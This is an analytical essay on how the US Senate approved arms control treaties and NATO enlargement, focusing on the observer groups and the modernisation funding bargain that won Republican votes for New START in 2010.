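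By the time the Senate debated the treaty in May 1988, Democrats controlled the chamber and Byrd was majority leader. The strongest opponents were conservatives in Reagan's own party, led by Jesse Helms of North Carolina. They had no realistic chance of defeating the treaty, but as Time explained when the hearings opened, the Senate could amend the text by a simple majority, and some amendments would have forced the two governments to renegotiate.

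Opponents tried ten times to change the INF Treaty's text, and no attempt won more than 26 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. Wallop, one of the original observers, proposed an amendment that Voteview (1988) summarises as a ban on producing any missile stage that resembled, or could replace, a stage of another existing intermediate-range missile. Helms's last amendment lost by 89 votes to 9, and he conceded defeat.

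A dispute over who could interpret the INF Treaty was harder to settle. Reagan's administration had recently reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to allow tests of his planned missile defence system. It relied on classified negotiating records, which the Senate had not seen when it approved that treaty. Democrats demanded the INF Treaty's entire negotiating record to prevent a similar reinterpretation.

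At least one senator read part of this huge collection, although the account in The Foreign Service Journal calls it doubtful that any senator reviewed it. A late change to the treaty had introduced the vague word "undertakings" into a standard clause, and Glitman worried that it might restrict cooperation with US allies. He had his interpreter find an archaic Russian equivalent that covered only formal acts. A senator who had seen the transcripts later told Glitman that he understood the reason for this choice.

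Joseph Biden and other Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee added to the resolution of ratification a condition asserting the Senate's right to interpret the treaty according to what officials had told it. Byrd then offered a revised version, which required the president to follow the understanding he shared with the Senate at the time of the vote. Twenty Republicans supported the provision. Specter, an observer since the previous year, led the opposition to it and lost two votes, by 67 to 30 and 64 to 33. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan welcomed the treaty's approval but said he still doubted whether the provisions on interpretation were constitutional.

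This disagreement was about the powers of the president and the Senate, so briefings about missiles and inspections could not have resolved it. Byrd had co-founded the group and Specter had joined it, and both wanted the treaty approved. It was also an election year. Democrats wanted the treaty but did not want the Republicans to get all the credit, and they asked for commitments on other matters before they would allow a vote.

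Reagan's summit with Gorbachev in Moscow at the end of May gave both parties a deadline. Conservative Republicans were willing to let the debate continue while Reagan was in Moscow, but the Democratic leadership pushed the treaty through in time. The opposition thus helped a Republican president overcome resistance in his own party, and used its bargaining power to get the language on interpretation in return.

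### How the observers voted

Wallop, an original member of the group, was one of the five senators who voted against the INF Treaty. He also voted against the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992). The Federation of American Scientists is therefore wrong to report that every original member voted for both treaties. START I, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, cut the two sides' long-range nuclear weapons by about 40%, by the estimate in Bush's *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (1992).

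| Original observers | INF Treaty, May 1988 | START I, October 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Wallop (Republican) | Against | Against |
| Stevens, Lugar and Nickles (Republicans) | None against | For |
| Nunn, Pell, Moynihan and Kennedy (Democrats) | None against | For |
| Gore (Democrat) | Not against | Did not vote |
| Goldwater (Republican) | Had retired | Had retired |

Warner, whom the Federation counts as an original member, also voted for START I. The correction has limited bearing on opposition support, because no Democrat in the original group opposed either treaty. Wallop belonged to the president's party, and years of access to the talks did not change his mind.

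### How much credit the group deserves

Annenberg Classroom, an educational site, credits the INF Treaty's easy approval to the link the group provided between senators and negotiators. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious, noting that the group was most active when both parties considered arms control a vital part of US policy, which makes the group's influence hard to demonstrate.

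The large majorities are a reason to doubt that the group decided either vote. The INF Treaty needed 66 votes and got 93, so 28 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. The same was true of START I. The observers may have influenced many colleagues, but it is hard to believe they won over 28 senators who would otherwise have voted no. Most Democrats already favoured arms control, and a Republican president with Reagan's record of hostility to the Soviet Union could reassure many conservatives.

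The Senate also approved similar treaties by similar margins without such a group. It consented to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty almost unanimously, long before the observers existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Modifying Arms Control Agreements, and More from CRS* cites a count of around 20 US arms control agreements over 60 years, of which the Senate voted down only one. In three other cases, it did not vote on a treaty that it would probably have rejected. These three cases are closer to what the group's founders feared than an outright defeat is, because the failures of the 1970s had all happened without a vote.

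In 1996 the Senate, by then under Republican control, approved a second START treaty while a Democrat was president. The vote was 87 to 4, according to GovInfo. A Republican administration had negotiated and signed the treaty, so the vote is weak evidence of how Republicans would have treated a Democrat's agreement.

Defenders of the group argue instead that support for the treaties did not exist in advance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the group built this support slowly, because its organisers made senators feel part of the process and there was no rush to vote. That is plausible for senators who had no firm view in 1985. But the Center was campaigning to revive the group and does not name anyone who changed sides.

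There is better evidence that the group improved the Senate's expertise. *Congress Needs Bigger Role in Arms Control* (Rojansky and Semmel, 2010) describes it as an informal think tank inside the Senate, whose members later helped pass laws to reduce the nuclear dangers created by the Soviet collapse. The best known is the 1991 law that Nunn and Lugar wrote to help pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Both men already knew the subject well when they joined, so the group deserves only part of the credit.

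In 1991 senators set up a similar observer group for the talks on a climate convention, a subject that divided them more, and a group of this kind was still active in late 2000. In July 1997 the Senate passed a resolution stating what it would require of the climate agreement then under negotiation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted that December, did not meet those requirements. The United States signed the protocol in 1998, but no president submitted it to the Senate. The administration knew what senators wanted when it signed, so a lack of information cannot explain this failure. Observers can tell negotiators what the Senate will accept, but the president still has to be willing and able to negotiate it.

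The arms control group probably made approval smoother and reduced the chance that a treaty would stall before a vote. It is less likely that either treaty would have failed without the group. Byrd also hoped that consensus would help agreements last, but the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019.

### The Senate NATO Observer Group

In 1997 the Senate created another observer group, to follow the enlargement of NATO. It is a useful second test because the president, Bill Clinton, was a Democrat and the Republicans controlled the Senate. Enlargement was also more controversial than the arms treaties had been. In April 1998 the Senate agreed to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than the 66 it needed. The administration needed many Republican votes to win, and this time the margin was small enough that a group of well-informed senators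 could have affected the result.

Senators were less able to change the terms of NATO enlargement than those of arms agreements. A new member joins under the existing North Atlantic Treaty, so the debate is mostly about which countries to admit and what it will cost. An observer group on enlargement is therefore useful mainly for showing senators what the candidates and allies are offering, and for giving allied governments an early idea of how the Senate will vote.

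The group later lapsed, and the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen and the Republican Thom Tillis revived it in 2018. The Senate approved Montenegro's admission by 97 votes to 2 in 2017, before the revival, and North Macedonia's by 91 to 2 in 2019, after it. In August 2022, under a Democratic president, the Senate approved Finland's and Sweden's admission by 95 to 1. This rough comparison gives no sign that the group added votes.

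Shaheen and Tillis make a more modest claim about Finland and Sweden. They say the group helped build support and move ratification quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to NOTUS's *The Senate's NATO Backstop Is About to Lose Its Biggest Champions*. The Senate voted only about four weeks after the allies signed the accession documents. The invasion gave senators a strong reason to hurry, but having a bipartisan group already in place probably made it easier to act quickly.

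The NATO group's members also keep working on an alliance that the United States has already joined, a role the arms control observers mostly lacked. They regularly attend NATO summits, where they meet allied leaders. In April 2026, after President Trump had repeatedly criticised the alliance, Shaheen and Tillis led a bipartisan statement of support. Bloomberg Government's *NATO Gets Bipartisan Show of Senate Backing Amid Trump Criticism* (2026) reported that the senators also stressed the Senate's say over any withdrawal. Tillis was defending an agreement that a president of his own party had attacked, and such defenders are valuable to partners who worry about the next government.

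That kind of support depends heavily on individuals. The group has no basis in law and has come and gone several times since 1997. In June 2025 Tillis introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1980* (2025), to establish it formally. Shaheen led a bipartisan delegation to the Ankara summit in July 2026, her last as co-chair. She and Tillis are both leaving the Senate, and unless the bill passes, their colleagues could let the group lapse again.

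## New START: the funding deal that won Republican votes in 2010

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. It also restored the on-site inspections that had ended when START I expired in December 2009. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. By then President Obama had promised to seek more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. He had negotiated over that money mainly with Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, who voted against the treaty.

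### Before the signature

In 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, proposed widening the work of the Senate's arms control observer group to cover missile defence and export controls, and it became the National Security Working Group. The Federation of American Scientists describes it as nearly dormant under George W. Bush, whose administration pursued few binding arms agreements. The group revived in July 2009, when Obama administration officials began briefing senators on the new talks with Russia.

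In the same month, Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, announced that each side would cut to between 1,500 and 1,675 warheads and between 500 and 1,100 missiles and bombers. The senators therefore had little chance to advise on the ranges for the treaty's most important numbers. About half of those invited to the meetings attended.

Kyl, a long-standing opponent of arms control treaties, was the group's co-chairman. He and the California Democrat Dianne Feinstein were the only senators who travelled to observe the talks, in Geneva in November 2009. When they returned, Kyl told the Senate that he hoped to support the treaty and had kept an open mind. But he spent most of his speech, in the Congressional Record's *NSWG Travel* (2009), attacking how the administration was negotiating. He complained that it had settled the cuts first and only recently turned to verification. START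 I's inspections were about to expire, and he had found no plan for replacing them in the meantime, which he said "borders on malpractice". He would have preferred to extend START I for five years. He also thought that Obama's coming trip to collect the Nobel Peace Prize had persuaded the Russians that Obama needed an agreement more than they did.

The Federation argues that Kyl came to Working Group meetings looking for weaknesses in the treaty so he could build a case against it in front of his colleagues. By its account, Senate staff responded by opening the sessions to every member of the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees and ensuring that a senior Democrat, John Kerry or Carl Levin, was there to answer him. The Federation's evidence about Kyl's motives is thin because it rests largely on an unnamed participant. Kyl's Geneva speech is consistent with this account, but he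 may also have given it because he disliked what he had learned. Levin thought the group had worked because it let the administration respond to senators' concerns before the text was final.

Congress had meanwhile given Republicans a legal basis for asking for money. Section 1251 of the defence authorisation act for 2010, which Obama signed in October 2009, required him to give Congress a ten-year plan for modernising the nuclear arsenal and its supporting facilities, but did not set the amount of funding. Congress also stated that the president should request enough money to maintain the stockpile over the long term, and that the treaty should not limit missile defences. Democrats controlled both houses, so the demand did not come from the opposition alone.

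In a letter dated 15 December 2009, all 40 Republican senators and the independent Joe Lieberman told Obama that they could not accept further reductions without "a significant program to modernize our nuclear deterrent", according to CBS News' *Senators Call for Nuclear Upgrades as Part of Treaty*. Their requests included longer lives for two existing weapons, the B61 and the W76, and a modern warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joined at the Hip*. Harvey quotes the warhead request more fully, showing that it could involve replacing or reusing components. The senators also claimed that section 1251 required Obama to submit a modernisation plan with the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What the strategic posture commission really says about nuclear reductions and modernization* (2010), which opposed the letter, quotes this passage.

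The letter's 41 signatories had more than enough votes to defeat the treaty, as The Daily Signal pointed out at the time. Unlike the round robin of 1919, the letter did not object to the terms under negotiation. Obama could satisfy its main demand without asking Russia for anything.

The senators had asked for the money to start in the 2011 budget. Early in 2010, before the treaty was signed, Obama requested $7.0 billion for work on nuclear weapons, almost 10% more than the year before. It is hard to say how much of this was a concession, because his defence secretary, Robert Gates, a Bush appointee, had argued since 2008 that the United States could not shrink its stockpile without either modernising it or resuming nuclear tests.

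### The $80 billion plan and Kyl's objections

Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. Obama sent it to the Senate on 13 May with the plan that section 1251 required. He proposed spending $80 billion over ten years through the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads. The administration also planned to spend well over $100 billion on the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the warheads.

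Republicans largely left it to Kyl to decide whether this was enough. "When he talks, we listen," said Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican. *The Ratification Premium*, by the political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, counts at least thirty exchanges between Kyl and the administration from August 2009 to November 2010. It treats him as an endorser, a well-informed legislator whose judgement colleagues follow when they vote.

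Kyl thought the $80 billion was mostly money the government would have had to spend anyway. That November, he and Bob Corker, a Republican senator from Tennessee, sent their Republican colleagues a memo titled *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements* (Kyl and Corker, 2010). They argued that about $70 billion of the total would only keep the existing sites running. They compared the people who maintain the warheads to a mechanic in a leaking garage built in 1942, responsible for eight Ferraris whose engines nobody had started since 1992, the year of the last American nuclear test.

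That left about $10 billion of new work. The Defense Department was to fund half of it, and the rest was to come from savings that depended on low inflation. The two senators doubted those savings would appear. They especially wanted more money for two large projects, a plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Both would replace buildings from the era of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

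They also worried that much of the increase would not arrive until 2016. By then, they wrote, the administration's commitment might have faded, "if it is still in office". They were being asked to give something permanent in return for spending that a later president and Congress would have to approve, which put them in much the same position as a foreign government that signs a treaty with the United States.

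Vice President Biden conceded in a letter of 15 September that costs would rise in later years. The next day the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 14 votes to 4. Kerry, its chairman, had postponed the vote once because of Republican resistance.

The November elections then made delay more expensive for Obama. With the Senate as it stood at the end of 2010, he needed nine Republican votes at full attendance. Republicans would hold 47 seats from January, and he would then need 14. In mid-November the administration offered another $4.1 billion over five years, which with later increases brought the ten-year total to between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion. Kyl and Corker broke down the five-year sum:

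| Purpose | Extra money over five years |
|---|---|
| Other construction and maintenance | About $1.7 billion |
| Pensions for contractors' employees | $1.1 billion |
| Work on the warheads themselves | About $1.0 billion |
| Plutonium laboratory and uranium plant | $340 million |

More than a quarter of the new money would therefore go to pensions, which the two senators accepted as necessary but did not count as modernisation. The two buildings they cared about most received the smallest share. The buildings' expected cost had meanwhile risen from $5.5 billion to between $7.9 billion and $12.3 billion, and the administration proposed to finish them up to two years later than previously planned.

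### Kyl's refusal and the turn to Corker and Alexander

Kyl declined to back a vote on the treaty that year, but The Washington Times (2010) reported on 16 November that he praised the White House's "good-faith" efforts, including its latest offer. Although the money was meant to win Kyl's support, the administration left the whole package in place after he refused and looked for other endorsers, as Kreps and colleagues describe.

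Corker was the obvious choice because he sat on the Foreign Relations Committee, was more conservative than the senator whose vote would decide the outcome, and had worked on the funding with Kyl for months. In a joint memo of 24 November, eight days after Kyl's refusal was reported, he and Kyl gave the administration a list of what was still missing. By the final vote, the administration had provided much of it, at least on paper.

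| What Kyl and Corker wanted on 24 November | What they had by 22 December |
|---|---|
| Faster completion of the two new buildings | Obama had to certify that he intended to speed up their design "to the extent possible" |
| Funding for both buildings committed in advance | Obama had to certify that he would request full funding once the designs were finished, over several years "as appropriate" |
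| A commitment to new nuclear-capable bombers and missiles | Obama had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines |
| Assurances from the legislators who control spending | Four senior members of the Appropriations Committee promised their support |
| No further US cuts without matching Russian ones | Obama had to certify that he would seek talks on Russia's short-range weapons within a year, but he could still make other cuts |

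The promise from the Appropriations Committee came in a letter of 16 December from the Democrats Daniel Inouye and Dianne Feinstein and the Republicans Thad Cochran and Alexander. The Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010) reproduces the letter and Obama's reply. The four senators supported the treaty and the full modernisation plan together. They asked Obama to request the money every year and to exempt it from any limit he placed on non-defence spending. On 20 December he agreed to treat it on the same basis as defence spending and to update the plan annually, and he promised to pursue the programme "for as long as I am President".

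This exchange dealt with a weakness in the earlier offers, which was that Obama could request money but not appropriate it. His commitment was more credible when the senators who would handle the request joined it. Kyl expected all four to hold the senior posts on the relevant committees in the next Congress. But no one could promise what Obama's successor would request.

Alexander announced his support the next day. He told the Senate that the treaty left the country with "enough nuclear warheads to blow any attacker to kingdom come" and that Obama had committed to making sure they worked. Alexander had voted against starting the debate six days earlier because he wanted more time for amendments. That motion had passed 66 to 32, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Update* (2010).

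The administration also sought endorsements from Republicans outside the Senate. On 2 December five former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, James Baker, Lawrence Eagleburger and Colin Powell, published a joint article supporting the treaty. They gave Kyl much of the credit for adding $14 billion to the original $70 billion. Condoleezza Rice endorsed the treaty five days later with two caveats, which a senator summarised in the Congressional Record (2010). She wanted modernisation to go ahead and the Senate to make clear that the treaty did not restore the Cold War link between offensive weapons and missile defence. Former president George H. W. Bush, who had signed START I, also urged approval.

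Richard Lugar of Indiana, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, needed no persuading. He had been an observer since 1985 and led the effort for the treaty alongside Kerry. But doubtful Republicans already expected him to support arms control, so his support carried less weight with them than that of Corker and Alexander, who could say they had held out for better terms.

### Missile defence and the resolution of ratification

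Many Republicans feared that New START would restrict American missile defences. The treaty barred each side from turning its existing missile launchers into launchers for interceptors, which American commanders said they did not want to do. But the treaty's preamble mentioned a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia declared when it signed that a large enough build-up of American defences could justify its withdrawal.

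Obama wrote to the Senate's leaders on 18 December that the treaty placed no limits on his missile defence programmes, and that he would deploy all four phases of a planned system in Europe if Congress paid for it. Corker, Lieberman and the Republican John McCain wanted this in the resolution of ratification, and the Senate accepted their amendment on the day of the final vote. It required Obama to tell Russia, when the two governments exchanged ratification documents, that the United States would keep improving its defences and did not regard this as grounds for Russian withdrawal. Senators also recorded their understanding that the preamble was not legally binding.

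The Senate accepted Kyl's amendment on the plutonium and uranium buildings the same day. He had first wanted certification that Obama would accelerate their design and request advance funding. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010), Kerry objected that this would add another hurdle for the treaty, and that engineers new to such complicated projects might make them slower and riskier. The final wording let Obama decide what was possible. Corker joked in the Congressional Record (2010) that he could call the treaty "the Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010".

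The opposition won substantial concessions, but none of them changed the text that Obama and Medvedev had signed, so Russia did not have to renegotiate it. Mike Enzi of Wyoming, who voted no, complained that supporters had rejected every attempt to change the treaty by warning that an amendment would kill it. He also objected that senators had seen only summaries of the negotiating record.

The funding commitments were also weaker than they might look. The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), committed the United States to providing at least the resources in the ten-year plan. If Congress appropriated less, the president had 60 days to report how he would make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty was still in the national interest. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, had wanted an explicit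 statement that a failure to fund the plan would be a basis for withdrawal, but the Senate settled for the report. Later budgets would determine whether Obama and his successors kept the bargain.

### The 71–26 vote

With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes. All 58 Democrats and independents supported it, so it needed seven Republicans and got 13. The three absent senators were all Republicans, and if they had voted no, the treaty would still have passed with four votes to spare.

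The 13 were Lugar, Corker, Alexander, Cochran, Robert Bennett, Scott Brown, Susan Collins, Judd Gregg, Johnny Isakson, Mike Johanns, Lisa Murkowski, Olympia Snowe and George Voinovich. All but Brown, who joined the Senate in 2010, had signed the letter of December 2009. Of the 40 Republicans who signed it, 12 voted for the treaty, 25 voted against it and three were absent. A senator's signature on the letter was therefore a poor guide to how that senator would vote once most of its conditions were met.

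Only Lugar, Corker, Cochran and Voinovich belonged to the Working Group. The Federation of American Scientists takes this as a sign that the group achieved little, and it is hard to argue that the group secured the treaty's approval. But membership is an imperfect measure of who learned from the briefings, because the meetings were open to all members of two committees. Collins, for example, sat on the Armed Services Committee and attended seven of its hearings on the treaty.

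Obama had good reason to insist on a vote before the new Congress met. Bennett, Gregg and Voinovich were about to leave the Senate. If the other ten Republicans who backed the treaty and every Democrat in the next Senate had voted yes, it would have had 63 votes, four too few. Some newly elected Republicans might have supported it, but Obama would have had to start bargaining again from a weaker position.

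The treaty probably also lost votes because of the timing. Alexander said that Democrats had "poisoned the well" by pushing other bills through in the last weeks of the session, driving away Republicans who might have supported the treaty. A few senators may have voted no for that reason alone.

### Why the money won senators other than Kyl

A side payment to a legislator often benefits that legislator's own state, but Kyl wanted a national programme. As Alexander noted, none of the nuclear facilities was in Arizona, Kyl's state. Once Obama had put the programme into a published plan, any senator who cared about the arsenal could count it as a gain, even though Kyl refused to support the treaty.

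Kyl's criticism also gave his colleagues a standard for judging the treaty. Few senators had followed the condition of the weapons laboratories before he took up the subject. When the administration came close to meeting that standard, Republicans could vote yes and still credit Kyl. Corker and Alexander, who both voted yes, credited him at length on the last day of debate. Alexander thought that cutting warheads without modernising the rest would leave the country with "a collection of wet matches".

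Corker gave the clearest account of the bargain. He agreed with Kyl that the treaty and modernisation were separate, but added that "we would not have the modernization commitments we have in hand today" without the treaty. This gave a senator who considered the treaty tolerable and the spending essential a good reason to vote yes, since defeating the treaty would have put the commitments at risk.

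The two Tennesseans had a local interest as well, because the new uranium plant would be built in their state at a cost of at least $4.2 billion. That may have made them more receptive, though neither gave it as a reason. Both also argued that the old buildings were unsafe and wasteful, and officials at Oak Ridge had told them that replacing the buildings would save about $200 million a year.

Collins welcomed the extra $4.1 billion in a letter of 3 December, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904, as Modified* (2010), but she would not commit herself until the administration explained what it would do about Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. New START did not cover these weapons, of which Russia had about 3,800 and the United States had fewer than 500. Gates and the secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, replied that they would seek negotiations, which Russia was unlikely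 to begin if the treaty failed. Collins then announced her support. Unlike the assurance Kyl had negotiated, the one she received added nothing to the budget.

It is therefore hard to say exactly how many votes the funding won. Alexander, Corker, Cochran and Collins all linked their support to modernisation in writing or in debate, but the treaty would still have passed by 67 to 30 if those four had voted no. The funding could have been decisive only if it also won over at least three others, either directly or because they followed Corker and Alexander. That is quite likely, because Republicans had relied heavily on Kyl to judge the subject, and Corker and Alexander had worked closely with him. Without a funding deal, Republicans who had signed the 2009 letter would have found it awkward to vote yes.

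### Kyl's case for voting no

Kyl denied that he had been offered funding in return for his support and had then gone back on the deal. On the last day, he told the Senate that it was "totally beside the point" for journalists to ask why another $4 billion had not satisfied him. He said he had been trying to find out what the work would cost and to pay for it efficiently. He guessed that modernisation would need about $20 billion over ten to twelve years, well above what the administration had added.

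Kyl also argued that the country needed this spending with or without a treaty. Thomas D'Agostino, the administration's head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, had called the plans essential "irrespective of whether or not the START treaty is ratified". All 16 expert witnesses at the Senate's hearings had spoken of the need to modernise. Kyl reasoned that if the money was justified on its own merits, receiving it was no reason to support a treaty he thought was bad.

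Kyl's objections to the treaty itself had changed little since Geneva, and more funding for warheads could not have answered most of them. In his speeches that December he criticised its verification, its possible effect on missile defence and long-range conventional weapons, and Obama's goal of a world without nuclear weapons, according to the Council for Livable World's *Kyl Forced to Rely on New START Supporters* (2010). The Council favoured the treaty and was trying to rebut him, but its list matches his earlier complaints.

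The Federation of American Scientists argues, less charitably, that Kyl used modernisation and missile defence to slow the treaty down and keep the administration from moving on to a ban on nuclear testing, which he strongly opposed. The two explanations are compatible, because a senator who sincerely disliked New START would also have had reason to delay whatever came after it. Republicans also had a partisan motive, since defeating the treaty would have denied Obama a victory. Kreps and colleagues point out that such motives are effectively impossible to tell apart from honest disagreement.

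Kyl voted against the treaty but kept pressing for the money. As Obama prepared his next budget in January 2011, Kyl said in a speech in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2011) that modernisation and missile defence had both been "closely tied to the Senate's support" for the treaty.

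## Whether the New START bargain was kept

In his January 2011 speech, Kyl called for at least $7 billion for nuclear weapons work in 2011 and $7.6 billion in 2012. Congress appropriated less than that in both years, and from 2013 Obama requested less than he had planned. Spending later rose far above the plan. The treaty ran its full ten years and a five-year extension, then expired on 5 February 2026 with no binding limits to replace it.

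### The plan and the budgets

The plan Obama sent Congress in November 2010 gave a figure for each fiscal year, which runs from October to September and is named for the year it ends. The figures below cover "weapons activities", the account that pays for warheads and the sites that maintain them. The planned amounts come from Kyl's speech in the Congressional Record and from a Republican bill, U.S. Congress' *Maintaining the President's Commitment to Our Nuclear Deterrent and National Security Act* (2012). The appropriations come from Nuclear Watch NM's *FY2013 NNSA Budget Tabulation For Selected Items* and, for 2013, from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*.

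| Fiscal year | Planned | Requested by Obama | Appropriated by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $6.87 billion |
| 2012 | $7.6 billion | $7.6 billion | $7.21 billion |
| 2013 | $7.9 billion | $7.58 billion | $7.58 billion, before automatic cuts |

Over the three years Congress provided about $850 million less than planned, or roughly 4%. For 2014 Obama requested $7.87 billion, according to the Department of Energy (2013). The plan had called for $8.4 billion.

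The first cuts came from the House, which Republicans had controlled since January 2011. On 11 February, six days after the treaty entered into force, Hal Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, introduced a bill that gave weapons activities $312.4 million less than Obama had requested for 2011. House Republicans cut almost $600 million from the 2012 request (Reif, *Fact Sheet*, 2013). In both years, the final law restored part of the money.

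In August 2011 Congress passed the Budget Control Act with votes from both parties. It slowed the growth of defence spending and provided for further automatic cuts, or sequestration, which could take another $500 billion from the Pentagon over a decade. Obama's next request, for 2013, was the first to fall below the plan, by $372 million according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

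The administration delayed the plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos by at least five years, expecting to save $1.8 billion over five years. That is about $360 million a year, close to the whole gap in the 2013 request. Reif writes that the laboratory was delayed partly because the costs of refurbishing the B61 bomb and building the uranium plant in Tennessee had risen so fast that they left too little money for it. His other reason is that the essential plutonium work could be done more cheaply in existing buildings for a time. The appropriations committees of both houses supported the delay, but the laboratory was one of the two buildings Kyl had cared about most.

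### The dispute over who broke the promise

In February 2012, Kyl accused the administration of breaking faith with the Republicans who had backed the treaty, according to a news report quoted in Heritage Action's *New START's "quid pro quo" Stops* (2012). He suggested that Obama might be using the deficit as cover for cuts to the nuclear forces that Obama had wanted all along. Alexander, who had voted for the treaty, doubted that the Senate would have approved it without the promised funding. Mike Turner of Ohio, who chaired the House subcommittee on strategic forces, spoke of a "very clear bargain" in his office's *House Armed Services Strategic Forces Subcommittee Chairman Turner Statement on Defense Department* (2012).

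Obama's defence secretary, Robert Gates, had described the deal similarly. Turner's bill quotes him as saying in May 2011 that the modernisation plan "played a fairly significant role" in the Senate's willingness to approve the treaty.

Reif, whose organisation had campaigned for New START, replied that House Republicans had made the first cuts and that a president cannot force Congress to spend money. He also pointed out that the November 2010 plan called its projections a "snapshot in time", which the administration would review every year.

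Reif is right about the order of events. Even Turner acknowledges in his bill that Obama requested the promised amount for 2012. But Democrats controlled the Senate, which had to pass the final budgets, and Obama signed them. His December 2010 pledge was also about what he would request, and from 2013 he requested less than the plan called for. Republicans therefore had a fair complaint about the later requests and a much weaker one about the first two years.

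Kyl exaggerated when he said that the cuts effectively eliminated the promised funding. The 2013 request was $710 million above what Congress had provided for 2011. D'Agostino (2012) accurately told the Senate that it was a 5% increase on the previous year, though Congress had already cut that year's figure below the plan. Feinstein, one of the four appropriators who had promised their support in 2010, noted at a hearing that the nuclear agency's whole budget would have grown by 17% in three years. The rest of the Energy Department would have shrunk by 9% (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2014).

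The Senate appropriators largely kept their word. According to the American Institute of Physics, they recommended the full request for 2013, while their House counterparts recommended $65 million less. The stopgap budget Congress passed that September held most energy and water programmes near their 2012 level but gave weapons activities the full amount Obama had requested.

### The attempt in the House to hold back the treaty

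In 2011, Turner and Kyl each introduced a bill that would have barred spending on the treaty's reductions unless the modernisation plan went ahead. The Arms Control Association's *Rep. Turner, Sen. Kyl Try to Rewrite Terms of New START Resolution* describes the bills as an attempt to undo the understanding on which the Senate had approved the treaty. The House put some of the provisions into its annual defence authorisation bill, and the Senate removed or weakened them.

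Turner tried again in March 2012 with a bill that would have added a penalty when funding fell short. The resolution of ratification required only a report. Under the bill, after such a report, the government could not have paid for cuts in deployed warheads until 120 days after the president certified that he had dealt with the shortfall.

The House Armed Services Committee voted 34 to 28 to add the bill to the next defence authorisation, according to Reif's 2012 review of the House's text. The full House voted 238 to 162 for a further amendment that would have barred cuts in missiles, bombers and submarines unless the defence secretary certified certain facts about Russia's forces. It passed the whole authorisation bill in May 2012 by 299 to 120. The White House threatened a veto if the restrictions stayed in the bill. The restrictions did not stop the reductions, which the United States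 completed on time.

The same House bill authorised $7.9 billion for weapons activities, $324 million more than Obama had requested. An authorisation permits spending, but only an appropriation provides the money, and House appropriators had just recommended about $7.5 billion. Republicans on the appropriations committee were therefore adding to the shortfall over which Republicans on another committee were threatening to hold up the treaty.

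### Why the side payment was hard to enforce

The Senate gave its consent once, for the whole treaty, and could not take it back. The promised funding was due in ten annual instalments, each needing a new request from the president and a new vote in Congress. Only Obama and four senators had made promises about those requests and votes. The House has no vote on treaties, so its members had not been part of the bargain, but the money could not be spent without their approval.

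When the funding fell short, Republicans had few good ways to respond. They could not take the United States out of the treaty, and Obama was not going to withdraw from his own agreement. Blocking the American reductions would probably have led Russia to stop its own, as the Arms Control Association's *Holding New START Hostage* (2012) argued. Russia would then have suffered some of the consequences of a broken promise between two American parties.

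Republicans could also refuse to support the next treaty. Heritage Action, a conservative campaign group, told senators to treat the New START deal as a warning when the administration asked them to approve the Law of the Sea convention and a nuclear test ban. That threat matters only to a president who wants another treaty, and senators may end up carrying it out against a later president who didn't break the promise.

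A staged bargain might have been easier to enforce. New START gave each side seven years to reach its limits, so in principle the two governments could have tied parts of the reductions to the American budget. But Russia would have had little reason to accept a schedule that depended on annual votes in Congress.

The programme probably survived because both parties wanted it. Gates had spent four years asking Congress for the money and thought in 2010 that he had "a fair shot" at getting it. But if the country needed the spending regardless of the treaty, as Kyl had argued, Republicans were trading their consent for something they might have obtained anyway. A side payment that the other party already wants to make is the most likely to be honoured, but it is also the smallest concession.

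### Extension, suspension and expiry

Both countries met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline, when the Republican Donald Trump was president. *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* (Devyatkin, 2026) reports that the treaty had worked smoothly until then, with 18 inspections a year. Republicans had mostly voted against New START, but they kept to it after returning to power.

New START allowed one extension of up to five years. The first Trump administration tried to bring China into arms control talks but failed in 2020, and it left office without extending the treaty. In early February 2021, Joe Biden's new Democratic administration agreed with Russia to extend it for the full five years. Biden did not need new Senate approval because the treaty already provided for the extension.

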